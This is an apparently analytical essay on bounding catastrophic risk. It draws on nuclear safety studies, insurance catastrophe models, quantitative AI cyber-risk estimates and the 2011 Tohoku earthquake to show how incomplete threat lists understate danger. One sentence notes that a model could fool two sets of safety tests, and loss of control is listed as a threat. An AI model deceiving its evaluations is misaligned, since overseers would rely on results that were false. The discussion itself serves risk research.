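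In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a mistake in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original ceiling. A flawed argument for safety doesn't mean that the danger is real, but people had relied for five years on a figure that this argument couldn't support.

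Some probabilities are too small to take literally. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at a conference in Oxford spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. It is hard to believe that anyone's reasoning about new physics is that reliable.

AI developers have not offered numbers like these, but the same formula applies to more ordinary ones. Return to the three threats at 0.1% a year each, and suppose the developer's analysis also concludes that unlisted threats add a negligible amount. If the analysis is right, total risk is at most 0.3%. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the analysis is wrong in some important way, perhaps because it missed a threat, and that the annual risk in that case is 5%. Then

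0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.294% + 0.1% ≈ 0.39%

This is about a third higher than the developer's figure, a much smaller correction than the thousandfold one in the physics example. The correction matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose the developer improves its safeguards until each listed threat has only a 0.01% chance. The listed total falls tenfold, to 0.03%, but overall risk falls only to about 0.13%, because most of the remaining risk comes from the chance of a faulty analysis. After that, further work on the listed threats reduces overall risk very little.

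One objection is that the 2% and the 5% are guesses, and that a careful estimate should not be replaced with one that depends on them. The total would be 0.31% if both were 1%, and 1.27% if both were 10%.

One reply is that leaving out the numbers amounts to setting the chance of error at zero, which is a worse guess. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to have accurate values, but argue that even crude ones can change how a low estimate looks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses AI risk and the *Challenger* space shuttle, adds that when people must make a choice, they have to use rough probabilities from expert judgement, because nothing better exists.

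This seems right as a defence of using the formula, but it doesn't make 0.39% a bound. That would require showing that the chance of error is at most 2% and that the risk given an error is at most 5%. Past mistakes in similar work give some evidence about the chance of error. The risk given an error is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what it should be.

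A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can help. The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider had several layers of argument: black holes would evaporate, any that didn't were unlikely to behave in the way a disaster required, and even if they did, the survival of dense stars ruled out the dangerous cases. In the AI example, suppose a separate argument supported the same 0.3% ceiling and had a 10% chance of being wrong. If its errors were independent of the first argument's, the chance that both failed would be 0.2%. With the risk in that case still at 5%, the total would drop to about 0.31%. A second set of tests on the same model wouldn't give this reduction if the model could fool both sets.

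### Completeness in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have argued for half a century about the risk from unlisted accidents. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident from a list of possible accidents. It mainly used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an event such as a burst pipe and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree traces backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

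The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recalls in its account of the study that some officials wanted to use the method to prove reactors safe. The three-year, $3 million project had limited data, but its executive summary presented the very low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid the uncertainty. After heavy criticism, the NRC set up an outside committee in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis.

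Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method and recommended using it more widely. But they couldn't determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and were certain that it had understated its margins of error. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to risk as the study claimed.

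They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building event and fault trees. They instead wanted analysts to show with reasonable assurance that any omitted contributions were small. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double overall risk, which is a much weaker standard than requiring a full list.

The committee split on whether the study had achieved even this. Some members thought that unidentified accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. They reasoned that nobody had found an important new accident sequence in the three years since publication, and that several hundred reactor-years of operation had produced no clear warning signs of one, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Other members had "a nagging uncertainty" that such a sequence would turn up. One of them, Frank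 von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdown risk was far below the limit set by experience.

The more optimistic members relied on operating history at least as much as on the trees. AI developers have less useful history, because their systems change so quickly that a few years without incident with older models are little evidence about the next one.

The committee also considered failures that cut across several event trees without a common trigger such as an earthquake. It saw no difficulty in principle, since an analyst who thinks of such a combination can draw a tree for it, and the study had found some. The question was again whether the analysts had thought of all the important ones.

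The NRC's later *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017) calls the uncertainty from anything a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) leaves out "completeness uncertainty". It divides these omissions into known ones, such as a decision not to model earthquakes at a plant, and unknown ones.

When analysts know that a list omits a threat, they can sometimes show that the threat is irrelevant, as an avalanche would be to an industrial plant in the desert. Otherwise they can use a bounding analysis, which must put an upper limit on both the likelihood and the outcome. They might assume, for instance, that any fire in an area destroys all the equipment there and that the fire-suppression system does nothing. By this standard, Meta's tests of the most that a model can do would not be enough to bound risk, because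 they set no upper limit on how likely anyone is to use the ability for harm.

Drouin and colleagues also want the criteria for dropping an item to account for the combined risk from everything the analysts have dropped. AI developers could adopt this rule fairly easily. They would need to record the threats they considered and rejected, put at least a rough ceiling on the risk from each, and add up the ceilings.

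None of this works for unknown omissions, because an analyst can't bound an accident that nobody has described. The guidance leaves them to other methods, such as safety margins. A reactor built to withstand more than the worst modelled accident has some protection against accidents outside the model, though no one can say exactly how much. Garrick, who had helped to develop these methods, wrote in a later paper for IAPSAM, an association of safety analysts, that incompleteness stood out over all other criticisms of quantitative risk analysis.

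### Complete by search or by construction

Most threat lists come from a search in which people read the literature, consult experts and study incidents. Such a list can be long but incomplete. *The AI risk repository* (2024) reviewed existing classifications of AI risk and found that some had been kept simple rather than exhaustive. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that taxonomies can seem more complete than they are when there is little data to check them against.

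Another way to make a list is to divide catastrophes by yes-or-no questions, which guarantees that the list is complete. Every catastrophe either involves a biological weapon or doesn't, so the list "biological weapons; everything else" can't miss anything. Critch and Russell build a more informative list the same way. They ask whether a unified group is accountable for the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state. Every society-wide harm from AI falls into one of six types, depending on the answers.

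They acknowledge that this kind of completeness is easy to achieve. A list that sorted harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive, but it would be useless. Their list is more useful because it draws attention to harms for which nobody in particular is responsible, such as the flash crash, and a developer studying only its own model could easily overlook these. But a developer can know that every harm falls into one of six types without knowing how likely any type is.

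Kaplan and Garrick had done something similar in response to critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, who distrusted any finite list of accidents. They added a category, "other", for every scenario the analysts had not thought of. They admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but thought it improved the argument. People could then ask what probability to give the extra category and look for evidence, instead of worrying about unknown accidents in general.

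Analysts always know that nothing in the "other" category has happened yet, because they would have listed it if it had. Kaplan and Garrick propose weighing this evidence with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, three years would pass without one 97% of the time, so three quiet years would be weak evidence of a lower risk. If the chance were 1% per reactor-year, 300 reactor-years would pass without a catastrophe only about 5% of the time, so a quiet record of that length would be real evidence that the risk was lower.

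Kaplan and Garrick also reply that every alternative to nuclear power has unlisted risks too, so an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to reject reactors. This is a fair point about choosing between options, and it would apply equally to a decision to pause AI development. But it doesn't help to bound total risk, because a bound has to hold for the option a developer actually takes.

A developer can make its list complete by adding "anything else", but the probability of that category is the probability of everything the list left out. Dividing the category can help if some parts are easier to assess than the whole. For example, a developer might separate the unlisted catastrophes that would require someone to steal its model's weights from those that wouldn't, and use evidence about its security to bound the risk from theft. It would still have to bound the probability of the rest,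 with no described routes to test.

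## How catastrophe models build their event sets

A developer cannot test routes that nobody has described, so one response is to describe many more of them. Insurers have done this for decades. An event set is the list of simulated disasters in a catastrophe model, each with an annual rate. According to the Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), event sets contain tens to hundreds of thousands of events. Even a list this long contains only what the modellers' assumptions allow, although Tabucchi and Grossi, in *2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Catastrophe Modeling Response*, wrote that the models of RMS, their employer, could consider "all possible events" that might affect an insurer's portfolio. Modellers make their most important assumptions before they simulate anything.

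### From a fault to an insurance claim

Modellers begin an earthquake model by mapping the known faults, and they usually treat the land between them as broad zones where an earthquake could start anywhere. Because written records are short, they also use satellite images, GPS measurements and the dating of old ruptures (Financial Protection Forum, *Earthquake Risk Modeling*, 2025). The model can represent an undiscovered fault only through the surrounding zone, which may allow nothing worse than a moderate earthquake. Modellers must also decide whether neighbouring sections of a fault could break together, because a longer rupture produces a larger earthquake.

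They then estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size. A common tool is the Gutenberg-Richter distribution, which dates from the 1930s and which modellers fit to historical data, as *Modelling catastrophes*, an article in Plus, explains. It can be written as

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or above, and a and b are constants for the region. Since b is usually close to 1, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Suppose a source produces an earthquake of magnitude 6 or above once a year. The formula then gives magnitude 7 or above once a decade, 8 or above once a century and 9 or above once in a thousand years. The modellers can check the first two rates against records, but they get the last one mostly by extending the line.

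The line continues indefinitely, giving a small rate even to magnitude 11, which no known fault is big enough to produce. So modellers set a maximum magnitude for each source, usually based on the size of the fault and its past earthquakes. This is reasonable, but it is also the step where a real danger can most easily be left out. In the example above, a maximum of 8.5 would exclude earthquakes that, by the formula, would occur about once in 300 years, however long the simulation ran. Tabucchi and Grossi report an assumed maximum of 8.3 for the part of the Japan Trench that produced a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in 2011.

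Some modellers avoid this choice. Temblor, an earthquake-risk company, builds a worldwide event set with no rule on maximum magnitude. In its comparison of earthquakes of magnitude 6 and above, 50 random simulated years look very similar to the last 50 real years. This comparison is a useful check on the more common earthquakes, but 50 years is too short to show whether the rates of the rarest ones are right.

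A computer then uses the sources, rates and maximums to generate the events. A 10,000-year simulation is 10,000 versions of the same year, some with no earthquakes and some with several. For each earthquake, the model estimates the shaking at every insured building from the magnitude, the distance and the local ground, since soft soil can amplify shaking. The modellers also choose which effects to include. If they model shaking but not the tsunami that follows, the model may miss much of the earthquake's cost even though the earthquake is in the event set.

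Damage curves then convert shaking into the share of each building's value that is lost. Modellers use engineering studies and past claims to draw separate curves for different types of construction, such as steel and concrete. If a building worth $400,000 suffers 15% damage, the loss is $60,000. The model applies the policy terms last, so with a $20,000 deductible the insurer owes $40,000.

Policy terms can greatly magnify a small error. Suppose a reinsurer has agreed to pay an insurer's losses between $100 million and $150 million. If the modeled loss is $105 million, the reinsurer expects to pay $5 million. If the true loss is 10% higher, the reinsurer pays $15.5 million, about three times as much.

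Each of these steps requires judgement. A poor damage curve only makes the estimated cost of an earthquake wrong, but a missing fault or a maximum magnitude set too low leaves the earthquake out of the event set altogether.

### The 1-in-200 loss

When an insurer runs the buildings it covers through the model, it gets an event loss table, which lists each event's annual rate and the loss it would cause that insurer. Modellers commonly assume that the events arrive independently at a constant average rate, as *Rapidly bounding the exceedance probabilities of high aggregate losses* (2015) does. The chance of at least one event in a year is then 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the sum of the events' rates. When λ is small, this chance is very close to λ.

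An exceedance probability is the chance that losses in a year pass a given amount. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) defines the "occurrence" version, which is based on the largest single event in the year. The "aggregate" version is based on the year's total losses. *NatPar* (2026), a paper on modelling disaster losses, notes that the two differ because one year can contain several events. The 1-in-200 loss, a standard that also appears in capital rules, has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year.

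The table below shows a hypothetical insurer's event set, which has only three events, with losses in millions of dollars. The last row is a fourth event that the insurer's modellers missed.

| Loss | Annual rate | Chance of a larger loss, three events | Chance of a larger loss, four events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 0.008 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 150 | 0.004 | (event missing) | 0% |

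Because only certain loss amounts are possible, the 1-in-200 loss is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding. It is 40 with three events and 100 with four. Adding the fourth event also raises the expected annual loss, which is the sum of each event's rate times its loss, from 0.72 to 1.32.

The insurer's 1-in-200 loss was less than half of what it should have been, but an auditor who checked each rate and loss in the original table would have found nothing wrong, because every row was correct.

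An omission can also leave the 1-in-200 loss unchanged. If the missing event had a rate of 0.002 instead of 0.004, the chance of a loss above 40 would be only 0.4%, so the 1-in-200 loss would stay at 40. It would stay there even if the missing event cost 15,000, although the expected annual loss would then be above 30. An insurer that watched only the 1-in-200 figure could therefore miss an event large enough to bankrupt it.

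### Uncertain events and missing events

Insurers have good ways to represent uncertainty in the entries of their tables. Homer and Li give a teaching example of three events with average losses of 500, 300 and 200 and annual rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The expected annual loss is 180. If each event always caused its average loss, the standard deviation of the annual loss would be about 232. Allowing for variation in the damage from each event raises it to 737.

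Uncertainty about the events in an event set can be very large, but modellers can study it by trying a higher rate or a different damage curve and seeing how the results change. They can't do this for an event that isn't in the set, because the model has no rate or loss for it to vary.

A wide range around a loss estimate may therefore not account for losses the model omits. Tabucchi and Grossi explain that some losses outside the model are too hard to quantify even as a range, so the uncertainty range cannot include them. In *Taking A Comprehensive View of Catastrophe Risk Worldwide*, the modelling firm AIR Worldwide notes that insured losses do occur in regions and from perils it doesn't model, and that its global estimate excludes them.

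A longer simulation reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for omitted events either. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics* explains that insurers estimate exceedance probabilities by ranking simulated years by loss. In a 10,000-year simulation, the 50th largest loss is the 1-in-200 loss.

If the four events above are simulated for 10,000 years, about 60 of those years should have a loss of 100 or more. By chance, roughly 9% of such simulations would have fewer than 50 of these years and would wrongly put the 1-in-200 loss at 40. A million-year simulation would almost never produce this error. But a million-year simulation of the original three events would also give 40, and the insurer would be more confident in that figure than before.

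Extra biology questions likewise give an AI developer a more precise score in biology and nothing more.

### When many insurers share a model

A good catastrophe model needs a lot of data and specialist staff, so many insurers license their models from a few firms. The insurer Amlin and the Oxford Martin School, a University of Oxford research centre, brought together insurers, brokers, modelling firms and academics to study the dangers of this reliance. This group, the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, wrote *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*.

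If ten insurers use ten models with different gaps, an event missing from some of the models will probably surprise only some of the insurers. If all ten use the three-event model above, they may all lose 150 in the same year after preparing for only 40. Their reinsurers may have relied on the same model. According to the Working Party, an industry that depends more on one source of knowledge gains less when that source is right and loses more when it is wrong.

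Using several models helps less than one might hope, because modellers who fit different models to the same historical data tend to make related errors. The Working Party gives an example from computing, where engineers had separate teams write the same program so that the correct versions could outvote a faulty one. The teams made similar mistakes in the same places.

Competition can push insurers to underprice rare catastrophes. An insurer that charges too little for common losses soon learns this from its claims, but one that underestimates a rare catastrophe can undercut its rivals for years before the catastrophe happens, and they may feel they have to cut their prices too. The Working Party describes this as a "race to the bottom". AI developers probably face a similar pressure, since a company that rates the risk from a rare threat as low can release its model sooner than a more cautious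 competitor, and the threat usually won't materialize.

People inside a company may also find it safer to trust the model everyone else uses. The Working Party notes that a manager has little to gain from assumptions that differ from those of other firms. Newton (2014), in *Catastrophe models*, describes how doubts can disappear as results move up a company, with modellers the most suspicious of their results, managers less worried, and the board receiving a summary as "absolute truth". Few insurers seem well placed to resist this. According to an Aon survey cited in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026), only 27% of institutions have a dedicated team to evaluate models.

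The Working Party's suggestions include analysing scenarios that don't depend on any model and testing what would happen across the whole market if a major model had a serious flaw. AI regulators could adopt the second idea fairly easily. They might ask, for example, which safeguards would still work if every developer's biology tests had missed the same ability.

### A threat model beside an event set

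A threat model corresponds roughly to a single event or a small group of events, but with much less information about each.

| Element | Earthquake event set | Threat model in a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | An annual rate for every event | Usually none; a capability threshold stands in for it |
| Severity | Magnitude, and shaking at each site | A type of outcome, such as a pandemic or the loss of control of a model |
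| Exposure | The location, construction and insured value of each building | Usually left open, and possibly everyone |
| Damage | Curves that convert shaking into a share of value lost | Seldom estimated, beyond a minimum level of harm |
| Validation | Claims after real earthquakes | Tests of the model's abilities, and a few incidents |

The gap in the frequency row probably matters most for bounding total risk. A test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but the annual chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to make one, how often they try and what else might stop them.

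An insurer knows its exposure, meaning which buildings it covers and for how much, so it can work out the most it could lose in one city even if its model of the local faults is poor. An AI developer can't similarly bound the group of people its model might harm.

Validation is a weakness for both, though to very different degrees. Insurers can use claims from moderate earthquakes to correct their damage curves. Those claims provide much less evidence about how often the very largest earthquakes occur, and an insurer may never see one.

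For AI, even moderate events are scarce. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to the pricing of AI services, finds too little data on AI catastrophes to estimate directly how strongly large losses would cluster, and concludes that the only option is to borrow from similar events such as cloud outages. The amount of data also varies between threats. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of data on software flaws and breaches, while experts on biological weapons have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

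### Attempts to put numbers on AI threats

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published some of the most detailed attempts so far to estimate these missing numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks by criminals and states that use AI.

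Like earthquake modellers, the researchers began by dividing up the possibilities. In the methods paper, they combined types of attacker, target and attack to get 560 possible scenarios, of which they modelled nine. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and removed near-duplicates, attacks where they expected little help from AI, and combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure.

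This pruning has much the same effect as a maximum magnitude. Amateurs generally can't attack a power grid today, but one of the main worries about AI is that it could give them abilities they now lack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards historically common attacks, but think it may be justified over the next 12 months because new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. That may be right, but it is an estimate of what the list leaves out, and they give no calculation for it.

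For each scenario, the researchers estimated

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

One scenario concerns criminal groups of about ten people who use ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. To estimate the number of attackers without help from AI, the researchers started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who use other people's ransomware. They judged that about 200 were groups of the right size, that 80 of these attacked firms of the right size, and that 32 of the 80 both encrypted and stole data. About 10 of the 32 would break in through flaws in public-facing software. Their final range was 1 to 40 groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year.

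This scenario is also narrow, covering about 10 of 700 attackers. Murray and colleagues explain that they often had to narrow scenarios to make their estimates more accurate, and that covering much more of total cyber risk would take many more models.

Nine cybersecurity specialists, out of 43 approached, agreed to estimate the effect of AI. They saw a series of hacking problems of increasing difficulty, taken from two standard tests of AI models. For each problem, they imagined an AI system that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated what criminals could do with that system. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such sets of estimates from each specialist. The specialists then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and revised their numbers.

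To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly picked one expert and drew values from within that expert's ranges. This preserves disagreement between experts but can't correct an error they share. Ziosi and colleagues consider the limits of expert judgement for frontier AI underexplored, and some of the answers illustrate those limits. One expert's figure with AI assistance was a third of their figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

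Human experts took part in only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the humans'.

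In the models, the estimated risk with the AI systems of October 2025 rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think the two decreases were partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems wise given how far apart the two kinds of expert were. The figures for "current" AI also leave out the more capable models that developers have released since October 2025.

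When an attacker could succeed in several independent ways, the model calculates the chance that at least one works. Analysts would normally add a "leak" term for the chance of success by a route they haven't modelled. If two listed routes have chances of 10% and 20%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. A leak of 5% would raise it to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 31.6%. The methods paper sets the leak to zero for simplicity and acknowledges in a footnote that it doesn't include every path. This is understandable in early work, but zero is almost certainly too low.

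Murray and colleagues raise a related problem with extreme losses. Their experts estimated the average damage and how uncertain they were about it, which probably understates the total harm if a few rare attacks cause most of it. They suggest modelling those attacks separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which insurers call an exceedance probability.

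Another approach has wider coverage but produces rougher numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors search systematically for ways an AI system could cause harm, assign each a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. Murray and colleagues describe the likelihood as the product of three probabilities: that the system has a capability, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. If these were 50%, 10% and 1%, the likelihood would be 0.05%.

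Bands that each span a factor of ten or more suit the quality of the evidence better than precise figures. The search can produce more scenarios than anyone could assess, which Murray and colleagues see as a drawback. At the end, the assessors combine the results for all the risks they assessed into a report card.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) focuses on making the list longer. It proposes that permanent teams write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes while insurance specialists estimate the probability and cost of each. Each group would then use the other's work in its next round. Over time, some unknown events would become known. The process could also temper some fears, because a story that requires many unlikely steps would be assigned a low probability once someone worked through it.

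*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) urges established catastrophe-modelling firms, including RMS and Verisk, to start modelling AI catastrophes. These firms have the right experience, but if most insurers licensed results from the same two or three of them, many insurers could overlook a catastrophe that one firm had left out of its event set.

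## The 2011 Tohoku earthquake and the limits of a modelled peril

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck off Tohoku, the northeastern region of Japan's main island. The tsunami that followed went over 10-metre sea walls, and nearly 20,000 people died. The three main firms that model catastrophes for insurers, RMS, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, all modelled Japanese earthquakes, but none had allowed for one this large on the fault that broke.

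### How far the earthquake exceeded the assumptions

The Pacific Plate slides beneath Japan at several centimetres a year along the Japan Trench, a subduction zone. Where the plates stick together, strain builds up until the fault slips and causes an earthquake. If the slip lifts the sea floor, it also causes a tsunami.

Sources differ on how large an earthquake Japan's official hazard work allowed for, probably because the official documents gave different figures for different stretches of the trench. In Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Aftershocks and the lessons learned* (2013), Maiclaire Bolton of EQECAT gives a maximum magnitude of 8.4 for the national hazard maps and 8.75 for EQECAT's own model. RMS's *Estimating Insured Losses from the 2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* (2011) puts the "maximum credible earthquake" on that section of the trench at 8.3. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan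 and Jackson, 2011) cites an official figure of about 7.7 for the Tohoku area.

Some of these gaps look small, but magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Kagan and Jackson use the definition

m = ⅔ (log₁₀ M − 9)

where m is the magnitude and M is the seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and the average distance it slipped. The energy released grows roughly in proportion to M, so an earthquake that is d units larger releases about 10^(1.5d) times as much energy. For one full unit, that is about 32 times.

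| Assumed maximum | Where the figure comes from | Shortfall | Energy of a magnitude 9.0 relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.75 | EQECAT's model | 0.25 | 2.4 times |
| 8.4 | National hazard maps, according to Bolton | 0.6 | 8 times |
| 8.3 | "Maximum credible earthquake", according to RMS | 0.7 | 11 times |
| 7.7 | Official map for the Tohoku area, according to Kagan and Jackson | 1.3 | 89 times |

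An earthquake with eight times the energy does not necessarily cause eight times the insured loss, because shaking levels off in the very largest earthquakes. A building on solid ground may fare little worse in a magnitude 9 than in a magnitude 8.4. Tsunamis, however, keep getting higher. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, note that the highest point a tsunami reaches on land is typically about twice the distance the fault slips, and larger earthquakes involve more slip. The error in magnitude therefore mattered most on the coast.

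Leaving the earthquake out of the models could also have mattered for insurers' capital. Kagan and Jackson estimate that an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more happens off Tohoku once every 300 to 400 years. Once in 350 years is an annual chance of about 0.29%. If an insurer's other modelled disasters had a 0.3% annual chance of costing at least as much as the earthquake, including it would have raised the chance of a loss that large to about 0.59%. This is above the 0.5% that defines a 1-in-200 loss, so the insurer's 1-in-200 loss would have risen.

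### Why the ceiling was too low

Japan's mapmakers had divided the trench into segments and expected each to produce earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8. They estimated a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years off Miyagi, a prefecture on the Tohoku coast. They also assumed that segments would not break at the same time, but five did in March 2011.

Adding up the segments' separate earthquakes would still have underestimated the size of the combined one. Five magnitude 8 earthquakes together release about as much energy as one of magnitude 8.5, which is a sixth of the energy of a magnitude 9. The fault can slip further when segments break together, so the combined earthquake can be much larger than the sum of the separate ones. The union bound works for the probabilities of disasters, but the sum of their sizes does not limit the size of a disaster that combines them.

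The mapmakers had reasons for their ceiling. The historical record for the trench went back about 450 years and, according to RMS, contained no earthquake of that size. Seismologists also had a theory that would explain this. In 1980, Ruff and Kanamori compared the largest known earthquakes in subduction zones around the world and found that magnitude 9 earthquakes seemed to happen only where the sinking plate was less than 80 million years old and moving faster than 50 millimetres a year. This made physical sense, because a young plate is warmer and more buoyant and should stick more firmly to the plate above. The rule put the maximum magnitude off Tohoku between 8.2 and 8.35.

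Stein and colleagues describe how the mistakes reinforced one another. The lack of giant earthquakes in the record seemed to confirm the rule, and the rule made it seem unlikely that any were missing. The known earthquakes were too small to account for all the plate movement, but seismologists inferred that much of it happened smoothly, without earthquakes.

The 450 years without a magnitude 9 earthquake were weaker evidence than they seemed. If such earthquakes occur at random, once every 350 years on average, a 450-year period has about a 28% chance of containing none. If they occur once every 1,000 years, near the top of the range seismologists have proposed for Tohoku, the chance is 64%. An empty record was therefore quite likely even if such earthquakes were possible, so it could not support a firm upper limit on magnitude.

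### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

An earthquake off Sumatra in December 2004 contradicted the 1980 rule well before 2011. Its magnitude was about 9.3, where the rule allowed for about 8. McCaffrey (2007), in *The Next Great Earthquake*, argued that seismologists had confused "improbability and impossibility". A magnitude 9 earthquake uses up about 20 metres of slip, and plates converge at 2 to 10 centimetres a year, so a subduction zone needs roughly 200 to 1,000 years to build up enough strain for one. But in most places, reliable records go back only a century. McCaffrey concluded that every subduction zone was potentially dangerous and that it might be folly to concentrate on some and ignore others.

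A year later, McCaffrey applied this reasoning to Japan, in a calculation that Kagan and Jackson reproduce. An earthquake that broke the whole 654-kilometre zone would have a magnitude of 9.0 and an average slip of about 16 metres. The plates converge at about 7 centimetres a year, and McCaffrey assumed that the largest earthquakes account for 43% of the movement. This gives

16.35 metres ÷ (0.43 × 0.0715 metres per year) ≈ 532 years

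between such earthquakes. McCaffrey had therefore published both the right magnitude and a plausible rate three years before the disaster.

Kagan and Jackson reach a similar conclusion by a more general route. They use the speed of the plates and the dimensions of the fault to estimate how much seismic moment must build up each year, and the catalogue of moderate earthquakes to estimate how much of it those earthquakes release. Only very large earthquakes can release the rest, and the amount left over determines how large they must be. Across the subduction zones they studied, the required magnitude was about 9.0 to 9.7, with no statistically significant differences between zones.

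They call this figure a "corner magnitude" and generally avoid the term "maximum magnitude", because no scientific evidence shows that any proposed maximum is a true upper limit. Beyond the corner magnitude, earthquakes become much rarer than the Gutenberg-Richter line implies, but their rate never drops to zero. This assumption is much safer for an insurer than a cut-off, because it keeps extreme earthquakes in the event set at a low rate.

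Kagan and Jackson wrote their paper after the earthquake, when the right answer was easier to see. But since 1997 they and others had published estimates of the maximum magnitude for subduction zones that ranged from 8.5 to 9.6, while studies of Japan had mostly put it between 7 and 8.5. One likely reason is that the global studies could combine evidence from many zones. The world's subduction zones together had about five magnitude 9 earthquakes in a century, though a single trench might go centuries without one.

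Japanese chronicles and layers of sediment also recorded a huge tsunami on the same coast in 869, known as the Jogan tsunami. Stone tablets in some villages marked how far earlier waves had come and warned people not to build below them. RMS noted in April 2011 that the 869 earthquake might have been a magnitude 9, and that research on it published in 2007 had not yet been incorporated into the national hazard maps. GPS measurements had also shown that the Tohoku region was under compression. The geophysicist Thomas Heaton explained in Scientific American's *Japan's Giant Shock Rattles Ideas about Earthquake Behavior* that the strain was building up too fast for earthquakes like those of the recent past to release it.

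The evidence about the 869 earthquake was less decisive than it looks now. A 2001 study of its tsunami deposits estimated a magnitude of only 8.3, so a mapmaker could have accepted the study and still kept a maximum magnitude of 8.4.

The modellers mostly replied that nobody could have known. Bolton called the earthquake a "black swan", an unknown unknown that nobody in the scientific community had believed would happen. McCaffrey's earlier writing shows that this is too strong, but it fairly describes majority opinion. In *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake*, Lay and Kanamori (2011) called it "a terrible surprise" for geophysicists around the world, and Kanamori had helped write the 1980 rule.

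All three modelling firms used similar language at an industry webcast that PropertyCasualty360 reported on 1 April 2011. But at the same event, a geologist from EQECAT put the chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake somewhere in the world at 4.6% a year, or about one every 21 years. This is close to Kagan and Jackson's figure of five a century. So the modellers accepted that such earthquakes happen about this often worldwide, but wrongly ruled out Tohoku as a place where one could happen.

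Mapmakers could also say that they had been unlucky. The official map gave less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years, or about once in 30,000 years, of shaking as strong as parts of Tohoku experienced. Shaking that strong occurred within two years, but very improbable earthquakes will sometimes happen even when the map is correct.

This defence is possible but not very convincing. If the map was right, the chance of such shaking in any two years was about 1 in 15,000. If magnitude 9 earthquakes happen there every 350 years, it was about 1 in 175. Someone who had given the higher rate only a 5% chance of being correct should have raised that to about 82% after the earthquake. (This overstates the case somewhat, because people singled out Tohoku only after the event, and on a large enough map some place will always be unlucky.)

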